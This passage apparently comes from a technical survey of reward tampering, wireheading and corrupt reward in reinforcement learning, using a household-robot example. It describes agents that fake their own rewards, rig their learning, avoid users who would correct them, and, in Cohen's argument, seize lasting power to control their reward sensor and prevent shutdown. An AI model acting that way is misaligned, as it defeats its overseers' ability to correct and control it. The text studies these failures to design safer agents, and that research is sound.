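B(r | s) = Σ_u C(u) × C(r | s, u)

In the chess example, one honest lost position is enough to determine C(u₁), because if B predicts a −1 there with probability 2/3, then C(u₁) must be 2/3. The toy experiment has ten unknown probabilities and only seven equations per state, so it needs at least two honest states, and two well-chosen ones were enough.

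The main attraction of the method is therefore that the designer doesn't have to list every way of tampering with the sensor. But they must know a few situations in which nobody has tampered with it, such as test runs in a locked laboratory. They must also choose the candidate utility functions, and Everitt and Hutter leave open which class to use and what happens if no prior over that class matches B exactly. The test requires exact equality, and Everitt and Hutter don't know how much error it can tolerate.

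The theorem also covers only one action and one reward. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe a version for many steps, called a corruption test, which permits a policy only if the agent's expected future belief in each candidate equals its current belief. They warn that sometimes no policy will pass. Suppose the robot's model of the world includes a phone call in which the owner said that mugs belong in the sink, but its beliefs about the task come only from the handset. The model predicts a +1 for the sink with near certainty, while under its task beliefs the odds are still even. Putting the mug in the sink then fails the test, although it is honest and correct. One suggested improvement is to compare the expected belief with what the agent would expect to believe under some default policy, rather than with its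 current belief.

Removing the incentive to tamper doesn't prevent accidental tampering either. In the neutral chess position, fixing the sensor at 0 passes the test and gains the agent nothing, but it would destroy later evidence. Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent will tamper only if it has a reason to, because tampering usually takes deliberate effort that the agent could spend on something else.

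### A likelihood that includes tampering

The restriction compensates for a fault in C. The state includes the sensor setting, and B uses this information to predict that a sensor fixed at 1 will report 1. C ignores it and treats the same 1 as an honest verdict. A correct likelihood would be

P(r | s, u) = 1 if d(u(s)) = r, and 0 otherwise

With the sensor fixed at 1, both candidates now predict a 1 with certainty, so observing it leaves their probabilities at 2/3 and 1/3. Losing on purpose is then worth −1/3. If the agent swaps +1 and −1, it knows that an observed +1 means an inner reward of −1, so it correctly concludes that u₁ is true. That plan is also worth −1/3.

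This works for any kind of tampering that the agent foresees. If one probability distribution both predicts the reward and interprets it, the average posterior must equal the prior:

Σ_r P(r | s) × P(u | s, r) = P(u)

Every action then has the value Σ P(s | a) × P(u) × u(s), and the agent needs no restriction. In the flat, a +1 that the robot typed itself has a likelihood of 1 under all three tasks, so the probability of "cups" stays at 0.54. Moving the ten red cups is then worth about −1.1 instead of 7.

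Such a likelihood is hard to write down. The designer has to specify, for every situation, how the number the agent sees depends on the number it should have seen. If the agent represents states as the internal activity of a neural network, the designer may be unable to tell from that activity whether the sensor is intact. Everitt and Hutter think a correct likelihood would probably solve the wireheading problem outright, because the agent could then simply maximise the expected inner reward, but they fear that specifying one will be too hard in most settings.

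The agent cannot learn this likelihood from experience either. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent never observes the true reward, so it has no examples of how true and observed rewards are related. A formula for human choices, such as the Boltzmann formula, describes the owner pressing a button but doesn't cover the robot pressing it for her.

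A designer could easily add a rule to ignore numbers sent while the robot is holding the handset, but the robot could still hide the apple core before the owner looks, or give the handset to a visiting child who presses +1 for everything. Verbal feedback gives the robot even more ways to distort the evidence. In an example from Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, a robot finds paper clips easier to make than pencils, so it asks its supervisor a leading question that is almost certain to get the answer "paper clips". A good likelihood would treat that answer as almost no evidence, since the supervisor would probably have given it whichever they wanted, but this requires a model of how people respond to leading questions.

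The likelihood can also wrongly class a real correction as uninformative, in which case the agent will ignore it. Even with a correct likelihood, the agent has a reason to seek more information, which Everitt and colleagues note could lead it to interrogate the user by force. Removing the gain from planned tampering also doesn't enable the agent to recognise a corrupt reward that it didn't cause.

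### Tasks that refer to the signal

Some candidate tasks make wireheading the right thing to do. If one of the robot's candidates is "make the handset's last number as high as possible", pressing +1 achieves it. This candidate also fits every number the robot receives, tampered with or not, so the evidence can never rule it out.

Everitt and Hutter prove that this problem disappears if every candidate scores only the inner state. If the sensor setting can change a candidate's score by at most a small amount ε, the value of each action is within ε of what it would be with a sensor that does not distort the signal. They also suggest that a very low prior for tasks about the signal might be enough to prevent the problem.

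The idea of scoring the world instead of the signal goes back to Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, who took it from the way people care about things they can't currently see. His agent first learns a model q of its environment from its actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, and z is a possible history of the model's internal states. A robot that scores its camera image would tape a photograph of a tidy kitchen over the camera if it could. If Hibbard's agent did this, the taping would be recorded in h, so its model would still have the mug on the table and the score wouldn't improve.

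Hibbard supports the proposal with two examples but gives no general proof. The proposal also requires a designer to describe the goal in advance, in terms that will match something in a model the agent has yet to learn. If nothing in the model matches "mug", the agent fails. Everitt and colleagues add that the utility function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and that the observations must contain enough information to show whether the task is done. Hibbard's method is therefore a way for a robot to pursue a known goal without fooling itself, but the robot in the flat would still have to infer the goal.

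### Learning that the agent can steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of these problems. The account applies to any rule that turns an agent's history into probabilities over reward functions, whether the evidence is numbers, words or demonstrations.

Their main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which. The child accepts whatever that parent says. Being a banker is the easier goal, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor function gives 1. What the child already knows about the parents makes a large difference:

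| What the child knows | Does the choice of parent change the expected answer? | Does each possible world have one right answer? | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | no | yes | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | no | no | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | yes | no | riggable |

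A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's policy π can change the reward function it expects to end up with. That expected function is

Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R

where h is a complete history and R a candidate reward function. The process is *unriggable* if this average is the same for every policy, starting from any point in the history. In the last row of the table, a child who wants an easy goal asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues observe that this isn't really learning, because the child is choosing a career by choosing whom to ask.

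A process is *uninfluenceable* if each possible environment μ already determines the probabilities of the reward functions, and the history only helps the agent find out which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The coin-toss parents example fails this condition. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes "banker" certain and asking the father makes "doctor" certain. No fixed probability of "banker" in that world can match both results.

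In the chess example, the agent could raise its expected belief in u₂ from 1/3 to 1 by losing and faking a reward, so its learning was riggable. The consistency test rules out such actions. A correct likelihood makes the learning process uninfluenceable, because the true utility function is then a fact that no action can change.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still lead the agent to behave badly. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss will determine whether it plays white with the goal of white winning, or black with the goal of black winning. Before the toss, the agent can press a button that swaps the goals but not the sides, so that its goal becomes losing the game. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will press the button, because losing on purpose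 is much easier than winning.

They also prove that any unriggable process has the same average reward function, and so the same best behaviour, as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments. However, the equivalent process may learn strange goals. In the coin-toss example, if both parents would say "banker", it learns a reward function equal to 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function.

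### Choosing what is worse under every candidate

Riggable learning can make an agent act against all its possible goals at once. Suppose again that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", but asking the mother now costs 1 under either reward function:

| | Scored as a banker | Scored as a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 point more in both columns, whichever career is right. But a child who asks the mother becomes a banker and scores 9, while one who asks the father becomes a doctor and scores 1. The child therefore asks the mother and loses that point.

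Armstrong and colleagues prove that this danger exists exactly when learning is riggable. Their theorem concerns *relabelling*, which keeps the learning rule but replaces its reward functions in a way that preserves weighted averages. A learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling makes the best policy certain to do worse than another policy under every candidate reward function.

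The proof constructs such a relabelling. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions, a and b, lead to different expected reward functions, R₁ and R₂. After the relabelling, action a scores 1 under R₁ and −1 under R₂, while action b scores 2 under R₁ and 0 under R₂. Action b is better by 1 whichever function is right. But the agent scores each action under the function it leads to, so a scores 1, b scores 0, and the agent takes a. If learning is unriggable, no action can shift the expected reward function, and an action that is certain to be better under every candidate also has a higher value.

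The theorem means that a designer who doesn't yet know what the reward functions will be can't rule out such perverse behavior from a riggable process. A particular riggable agent may not behave this way with the reward functions it actually has.

### Asking what the evidence would have been

Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can become uninfluenceable if the agent uses hypothetical evidence. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise the reward function that will be in an envelope in an hour. The agent can then write a reward function and put it in the envelope. If the instruction refers instead to the function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on, writing a new one does not change which function the agent must maximise.

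Formally, the designer picks a default policy π₀ that the agent cannot change. For each environment, the agent calculates what it would have learned by following that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h)

The agent then does whatever scores best under the inferred reward function. Its actual behaviour can help it find out which environment it is in, but can't change what the default policy would have revealed there.

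They tested this with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, on a four-by-three grid. The agent starts with money on one side of it and a stethoscope on the other. The father is one square away and the mother two squares away in the opposite direction. Each turn costs 0.1. A standard agent accepts the answer of the first parent it visits, and treats the two careers as equally likely until then. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The table gives the values of the policies that the agents learned over 1,000 runs in each case:

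| The parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Score by its own reckoning | True score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Known: both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown and independent | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Unknown but the same | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

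In the first case, the standard agent makes a trip to hear an answer it already knows, because the banker function becomes certain only when it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would commit it to the harder goal. In the third, it asks the father only because he is closer.

The results illustrate the theory well, but the comparison favours the counterfactual agent because the experimenters defined the mother's answer as correct and also told that agent to rely on her. If the father's answer had been the correct one, the agent would still have relied on the mother and pursued the wrong career.

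Choosing the default policy is therefore a large part of the problem. If the household robot's default is to sit on its charger, the owner would never have sent it a number, and the counterfactual evidence is empty. A more useful default would move a cup of each colour and wait for her response, but this works only if the designer guessed that colour might matter. Everitt and Hutter noted in 2018 that the agent can't request the information it needs, and gets it only if the default policy would have come across it. They suggest a default that explores at random or seeks knowledge.

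The method does not need a hand-written likelihood for tampered evidence. Everitt and colleagues explain that the agent can learn how people respond to its behaviour and use this to predict how they would have responded to the default policy, provided that the same causes operate in both cases. But the agent may then ignore a real correction. If the owner sees the robot stacking wet cups on her newspaper and sends −1, the robot could disregard that feedback because she would have had no reason to object under the default policy.

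### Planning with present beliefs

A seemingly simpler design has the agent judge every plan by its current beliefs, so that future evidence can't affect the score. Everitt and colleagues compare this with the other designs in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on two switches that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

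| Design | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximises the observed reward | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything |
| Uses its current reward function and foresees that a correction would change its later actions | Leaves the switches alone but avoids the user |
| Uses its current reward function and plans as if it will never change | Leaves the switches alone and doesn't avoid the user |
| Learns the intended function, with a correct likelihood | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
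| Predicts what the user would have set under a default policy | Collects diamonds |

These behaviours were derived from causal diagrams, not by training agents. An agent that foresees the correction avoids the user because its later self would collect diamonds, which is a failure by its current standards. This is also why Everitt and Hutter designed their 2016 agent to use its future beliefs about the task, even though the simplified value formula contains only its current beliefs.

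An agent that plans as if its reward function will never change accepts corrections, but it has no reason to look for them. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report describes such an agent that has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, although its reward function doesn't yet reflect this. The agent may steal anyway and stop only after someone corrects it. Everitt and colleagues propose combining the approaches in an agent that learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if nobody will ever alter its learning process. People could then replace a faulty learning process without the agent resisting.

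### When there is no settled fact to learn

Uninfluenceable learning can still produce the wrong goal. The forum post *Reward function learning* describes a household robot that doesn't know whether to cook or wash. An adult in one room knows the answer, and an infant in another answers at random. The rule "do what the adult says" is uninfluenceable, but so are the rules "do what the infant says" and "do the opposite of what the adult says". A robot that never learns is also uninfluenceable. The designer still has to identify whose answers count and what they mean.

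The post also warns that learning from human feedback is generally riggable, because the agent's actions affect the feedback. Armstrong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about any process that people can modify while the agent is running. Making such a process uninfluenceable would require settling a great deal in advance, including exact definitions of terms such as "asking" and "parent". This is awkward for a designer who leaves the task open because a future owner will decide it. The post suggests that a small amount of rigging might be acceptable in exchange for other benefits, and that researchers should try to measure and limit it.

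A reader of the post objected that the problem may be easier than this. An agent could keep its learning separate from its planning, never predict how its questions will change people's answers, and act on its best current guess while staying open to correction. The post's author replied that asking people about their preferences reveals them, but also leads people to work out what they want and sometimes to form new preferences. The author sees no clear line between helping people do this and manipulating them.

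The disagreement is about whether the owner's wishes exist before the robot asks. She may never have thought about old newspapers. She may say yes if the robot asks whether to keep her papers safe on the table, and also if it asks whether to clear away the old papers. Either answer would be sincere, and she might stick to it afterwards. A robot that predicts this can choose its task by choosing the question, and no earlier fact about her determines which question it should ask.

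## When the observed reward is wrong

An agent can receive the wrong reward even if it never plans to tamper with its reward. Suppose the household robot goes into the shower to clean it, and water gets into its reward sensor. The sensor then reads 1, the highest possible reward, for as long as the robot stays there. The robot can't tell from its observations whether the 1 came from its owner. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar showering robot as an example of *corrupt reward*, an observed reward that differs from the true reward of the state.

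### True reward, observed reward and corruption

Their model adds one element to the ordinary Markov decision process. Every state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and a *corruption function* C turns it into the number the agent sees:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

C_s turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged in a room where the sensor works. C has the same role as the delusion function in value reinforcement learning, except that the agent there knew what each sensor setting did to the reward, while here it knows neither Ṙ nor C.

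The model is the same whatever causes the error. In a boat-racing game, an agent scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. The fault was in the scoring rule rather than a sensor, but the agent still observed a high reward in a state with a low true reward. The error also does not average out like random noise, because the shower gives a reading of 1 every time.

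Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its *regret*, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows Ṙ and C from the start. They look at the *worst-case regret*, the largest regret in any world of a given class, because a designer can't be sure which flat the robot will end up in.

### A mirror image for every world

Suppose first that the designer rules nothing out, so any true reward function can go with any corruption function. Every world then has a mirror image, with

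Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

Good states become bad and bad ones good, but the new corruption function hides the change:

C⁻_s(Ṙ⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

In any given state, the agent sees the same number in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both. A state's true rewards in the two worlds always add up to 1, so if the agent earns a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world, it earns t − G in the mirror image.

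Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the original world. The worst policy in the original world is the best one in the mirror image, where it earns t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world. Choosing the world where M − m is largest gives the *no-free-lunch theorem*: the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

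To see what the factor of two means, suppose the sensor reads 1 in both the kitchen and the shower, but one of them is really worth 1 and the other 0. Over 100 steps, a robot that always stays in the shower could lose all 100. If it splits its time evenly, it loses 50 whichever room is the good one, and no robot can guarantee a smaller loss. It can do this without ever looking at its rewards. If instead there are ten rooms that all give a reading of 1 and only one is worth anything, no robot can be sure of losing less than 90%.

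As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem isn't surprising, because unrestricted corruption leaves no connection between the observed reward and the true one. This is the same kind of ambiguity as the sign symmetry of "dak" and "lum", and the designer again has to resolve it with an assumption.

### An evidential agent with only two corrupt states

An obvious assumption is that corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues divide the states into *safe* ones, where the reward is always correct, and *risky* ones, of which at most q are corrupt. A state in the laboratory that built the robot might be safe. They also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

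They then consider two agents that hold probabilities over all the possible worlds and update them by Bayes' rule. One maximises the expected observed reward. The other, following the evidential reading, maximises the expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence about it. By *Theorem 16*, if there are n risky states and q is at least 2, there are classes of such worlds where both agents have a long-run average regret of 1 − 1/n per step.

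A flat with six risky rooms shows why:

| Room | Observed reward | True reward if the sensor is right everywhere | True reward in the bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 2/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 |
| Study | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| Living room | 4/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| Kitchen | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

Once the robot has visited every room, it can learn nothing more, because revisiting a room only produces the same number. If its prior favours accurate readings, it settles in the shower. It does the same in the bad case, where it receives 1/6 per step instead of the 1 it would have received in the hall, so its average regret is 5/6. With 100 rooms, the regret could be 0.99, even though only two rooms are corrupt.

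A different prior changes which case is bad but doesn't eliminate the problem. If the designer chooses a prior that treats perfect scores as suspect, the robot may prefer the kitchen, and the bad case is then a kitchen worth 1/6 and a hall worth 1. The proof works for whichever room the robot prefers, and excludes only priors under which it prefers no single room.

This suggests that treating reward as evidence is not a sufficient safeguard. The robot in the shower has drawn a reasonable conclusion from evidence that can't show which rooms are corrupt. It isn't wireheading in the usual sense, because it doesn't value the reward for its own sake. An evidential agent does better than a reward maximiser only if it can find out where the signal is wrong, which it can't do from its rewards alone.

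The theorem concerns the worst world in a class, so it doesn't show that evidential agents usually fail. For example, a robot whose designer had told it that water ruins sensors would stay out of the shower. If a robot chose its room without regard to the readings, two faults out of 100 would rarely strike exactly the wrong rooms. But a fault that raises a reading also attracts the robot, so even a single rare fault can determine where it spends its time.

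### Checking one place from another

The robot learns about the shower only while it stands there with a wet sensor. If the reward observed in a state is too high, nothing contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues therefore study *decoupled feedback*, where an agent in state s may receive a report on another state s′. For example, while the robot is in the kitchen, its owner might tell it what she thinks of robots that stand in showers.

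Corruption now depends on where the agent is when it receives the report, not on the state the report is about. In the simplest case there are only two states, the kitchen and the shower, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the reports that arrive there. The robot hears that the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1. The table shows which places would have to be corrupt for each possible truth:

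| True rewards (kitchen, shower) | If each place reports only on itself | If each place reports on both |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | neither | neither |
| 0, 0 | shower | both |
| 1, 1 | kitchen | both |
| 1, 0 | both | both |

With ordinary rewards, the robot can rule out only the last row. With decoupled feedback, it can rule out every row except the top one, because the others would need two corrupt places, so it can conclude that the shower really is worth 1.

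Two places were enough only because their reports agreed. If the kitchen had reported 0 for the shower and the shower had reported 1, one of them would be corrupt and the robot couldn't tell which. A third place would settle it by majority vote. In general, if at most q states are corrupt, most reports from any group of more than 2q states are correct. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward function in finite expected time if it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. The average regret of the evidential agent then falls to zero.

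The time limit in the proof is too long to be of much practical use, because the agent explores by walking at random. The limit is 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³ steps, where |A| is the number of actions, |S| is the number of states, and D is the largest expected number of steps between any two states by the quickest route. For ten states, four actions and a D of 5, that is about 21 billion steps. An agent that explored deliberately should need far fewer.

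Some kinds of evidence fit the conditions better than others. Stories can describe any situation, and the agent can receive them almost anywhere. A person can carefully evaluate other states while the robot is in the laboratory. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a borderline case, because a person's actions mostly give information about nearby states. Suppose steam in the bathroom makes the robot mistake a person's "come out" for "stay", and her actions elsewhere reveal nothing about whether she wants it there. If the robot thinks misreading is unlikely, it will conclude that she wants it in the bathroom. Everitt and colleagues construct a formal example of this kind in which the agent suffers the maximum regret, though it is more contrived than the equivalent example for ordinary rewards.

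Decoupling also can't correct a mistaken evaluation, however many observers there are. If the owner wrongly believes that the shower keeps the robot clean, she will praise it in every room, and a majority vote will confirm her mistake. The theorem covers only faults in receiving the evaluation. It also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that the corruption doesn't change over time, so it doesn't cover a robot that can damage more sensors as it goes.

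### Choosing at random among good options

If the robot can't check its rewards against another source, it can avoid relying too heavily on the highest one. A *quantilising* agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least a threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there. Everitt and colleagues take the idea from Jessica Taylor, who proposed it as a safer alternative to maximising.

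The guarantee takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose k states pass the threshold. At most q of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth nothing. The others are worth at least δ, so the average true reward is at least

δ(1 − q/k)

In the easy environments described above, k is at least (1 − δ)n, where n is now the total number of states. A higher threshold therefore raises the reward of each honest state but makes the corrupt ones a larger share of the list. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which limits the average regret to

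1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

With two corrupt states in 2,000, this is about 0.06, while the two Bayesian agents could have a regret of 0.9995. In the six-room flat with two faults, it is 0.82, hardly better than the shower robot's 0.83. Quantilisation works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

Randomness helps here because the corrupt states are the ones a maximiser would choose. It would not help if faults occurred at random. The usual ways of adding randomness aren't enough, because they randomise over actions rather than states. If 99 of the robot's 100 actions lead to the shower and one leads to the kitchen, a random action nearly always ends in the shower. A quantilising agent chooses at random between the two rooms, so it ends up in the kitchen half the time.

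Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Each agent took a million steps in each of 100 runs. The table shows the average true reward per step:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
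|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning observed an average reward of about 0.92 because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Softmax Q-learning, which chooses better-looking actions more often, did only slightly better. The quantilising agents observed about as much reward as Q-learning but earned far more true reward.

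With two or four goal tiles, the results are close to the theoretical predictions. A random choice among four goal tiles and one corrupt one should give 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. With one goal tile, a random choice should give 0.45 at any of these thresholds, but the agents earned much less, so something other than the simple rule must have affected those runs. The results also varied a lot from run to run, as one would expect when an agent picks one tile, possibly the corrupt one, and stays on it.

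In most tasks, an agent can't earn reward by standing still. For these tasks, Everitt and colleagues define a version that chooses among whole policies. It must ensure that the policies earn their rewards in different states, because otherwise it might choose among many policies that all lead to the same state. They call this version unsuitable for practical use, and its guarantee is often weak because an agent spends much of its time travelling between rewarding states.

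### Why a capable agent might test its reward

In these examples the agent comes across corrupt states while it explores. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable agent would have a reason to look for them. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

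Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as a reward. The designers have thus solved the problem of measuring what they want. The agent still has to work out what its reward depends on, and at least two models fit everything it has seen:

- The reward is the number on the box. Cohen calls this the *distal* model, because the box is further from the agent.
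- The reward is the number the camera sees. This is the *proximal* model.

As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, past rewards fit both models equally well. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera when the box shows 0.4. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal model predicts a reward of 1. The agent receives 1, because its reward comes from the camera, so it discards the distal model.

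Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how long the agent has left. Suppose the household robot receives a reward of 0.6 an evening, could receive 1 by controlling its own reward, and assigns the proximal model a probability of 10%. To run the test, it gives up one evening's reward of 0.6. With 1,000 evenings left, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.4 × 999, or about 40, so it should test. With five evenings left, the expected gain is only 0.16, which is less than the 0.6 it would give up, so it shouldn't. At 1,000 evenings, even a probability of 0.2% for the proximal model would justify the test.

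If the proximal model is right, the best plan is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering for as long as possible. Minor tampering would be a poor plan because people would notice and switch the agent off. An agent that maximises long-term reward would therefore seek enough power to prevent that, then use any remaining resources to make its control slightly more secure. In The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

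The argument depends on six assumptions. Cohen accepts that some agents won't meet them all:

| Assumption about the agent | Objection | Cohen's reply |
|---|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | Training may produce an agent that does the task without representing reward at all | To succeed at unfamiliar tasks, it has to work out from its observations what counts as success |
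| It plans rationally and knows when information is worth the cost | Designers can build agents that plan differently | Cohen has designed one, but thinks that ordinary progress is unlikely to produce one by accident |
| It doesn't start out thinking the proximal model far less likely than the distal one | For a chess program, "winning gives reward" is much simpler than a theory about computers on Earth | That is true for chess, but an agent in the real world has to model cameras and computers anyway |
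| It can test the models cheaply | An agent with few actions or a short horizon can't | That is also true, but a capable agent with many actions can usually find a cheap test |
| Some available course of action would give it lasting control over its reward | Taking that much control is very hard, and people could isolate the agent | A rich enough set of actions probably includes a way, though strict isolation might remove it |
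| It can beat weaker opponents if winning is possible | People could use other AI agents to guard it | Guards that also maximise reward would accept an offer of maximum reward for themselves |

The interviewers' most persistent question is whether an agent would care about reward at all. In the online essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that people misunderstand the role of reward. Training selects policies that earned reward, much as a breeder selects the best dog from each litter, and the dogs need not know or care why they were chosen. Similarly, natural selection favoured having many descendants, but most people don't pursue that as a goal.

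Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to work out the goal of each game, perhaps by watching the score. The agent has to observe whatever it treats as information about its goal, so it could interfere with that information. A chatbot that looks for phrases such as "perfect, that's great" could arrange to hear them. As for people, Cohen thinks evolution is a slow and crude way to select a policy. A learning algorithm can also train on imagined situations, while evolution has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks.

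This reply shows that a flexible agent needs some observation to guide it, but not that the agent will value the observation more than the task. Cohen says that an agent could simply want to win at chess, but only if it started with an enormous bias towards that goal. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third assumption, which is about priors, and nobody has measured those in an agent of this kind.

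The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin suggests that current methods can produce strong biases unintentionally. Cohen sees this behaviour as a limit on the agent's abilities, and expects a more capable agent to try the likelier goal and switch to another if the reward doesn't arrive. That is plausible for an agent that keeps receiving rewards, but Cohen offers no experiment to support it.

A designer might try to prevent the test from succeeding by pressing a button whenever a reward is wrong, such as when paper covers the camera. The agent could then adopt the model "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which also fits the new data. Enough such corrections might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would never consider it. Cohen would like researchers to investigate this.

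The argument applies to an evidential agent unless it starts with a likelihood that allows for tampering. Cohen also doesn't think inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem. The agent might conclude that people act to help someone, or that they act to have human-like actions recorded on its machine. Both explain the recordings equally well, although the agent may initially find the second less plausible.

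### Designs that break an assumption

Cohen treats the list of assumptions as a guide to safer designs, each of which makes at least one of them false. For example, an agent that cares only about the next few rewards gains little from running a test or seizing power. But the designer has to define the horizon carefully, because an agent that maximises its reward over the next hour might spend that time breaking the clock that determines when the hour ends.

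Cohen proposes combining a short horizon with isolation. The agent and a human operator share a sealed room, and the agent's goal covers only rewards it receives before the door opens. The agent could still deceive the operator to earn more reward, but it would gain nothing from what happens outside after the operator leaves. However, it can help the rest of the world only through what the operator learns.

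A *pessimistic* agent judges each plan by the worst prediction among its plausible models of the world. If it considers enough models, at least one will predict a bad result for any radically new plan. When every plan looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act for it, and learns from the results which actions are safe. In Cohen's theoretical version, it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor.

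Quantilisation can also work with human behaviour instead of a list of states, so that the agent imitates only a person's best-rewarded actions. This fails if the selection is too strict for the accuracy of the model of human behaviour. Suppose the model gives some strange action a probability of one in a million, only because the model is uncertain. An agent that picks from the best trillionth of actions may then stop imitating people and choose that action.

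### When rewards go missing

A more common fault is that the agent receives no number at all. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot much like ours, which gets its rewards from the homeowner and from sensors around the house. If it spills water while she is out, it receives no penalty even though the floor is wet.

Their model separates the task from the *monitor*, the process that decides what the agent sees of its reward. The environment produces a reward rᵉ after every action. The monitor, which has its own state sᵐ and responds to its own actions aᵐ, passes on a number r̂ᵉ:

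r̂ᵉ ~ M(rᵉ, sᵐ, aᵐ)

The monitor may return the symbol ⊥, meaning that the agent can't see the environment reward, rᵉ. Asking to be monitored can bring a positive or negative reward, rᵐ. The agent has to maximise the discounted total of rᵉ + rᵐ, including every rᵉ it never sees. Avoiding the owner or breaking a sensor therefore doesn't help, because the monitor affects only what the agent observes. The problem's definition treats the observed reward as evidence of how well the agent has done.

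If the owner usually sends −1 for a spill and the robot records ⊥ as 0 when she is away, it learns that it can spill water freely in her absence. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, report that replacing missing rewards with 0, or leaving those steps out of training, can lead to poor policies. They get better results with a learned reward function that fills in the missing rewards, much like the internal reward model in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment.

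A standard way of exploring also fails when rewards are hidden. An *optimistic* agent assumes that anything it hasn't tested is very good, so it tries it. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example with a small coin nearby and a large coin further away, where the agent sees a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button that carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable and takes the closer one. It sees no reward, so nothing corrects its estimate, and it takes the small coin again. It would have to press the button to get information, just as the robot moved one red cup to learn about the other nine.

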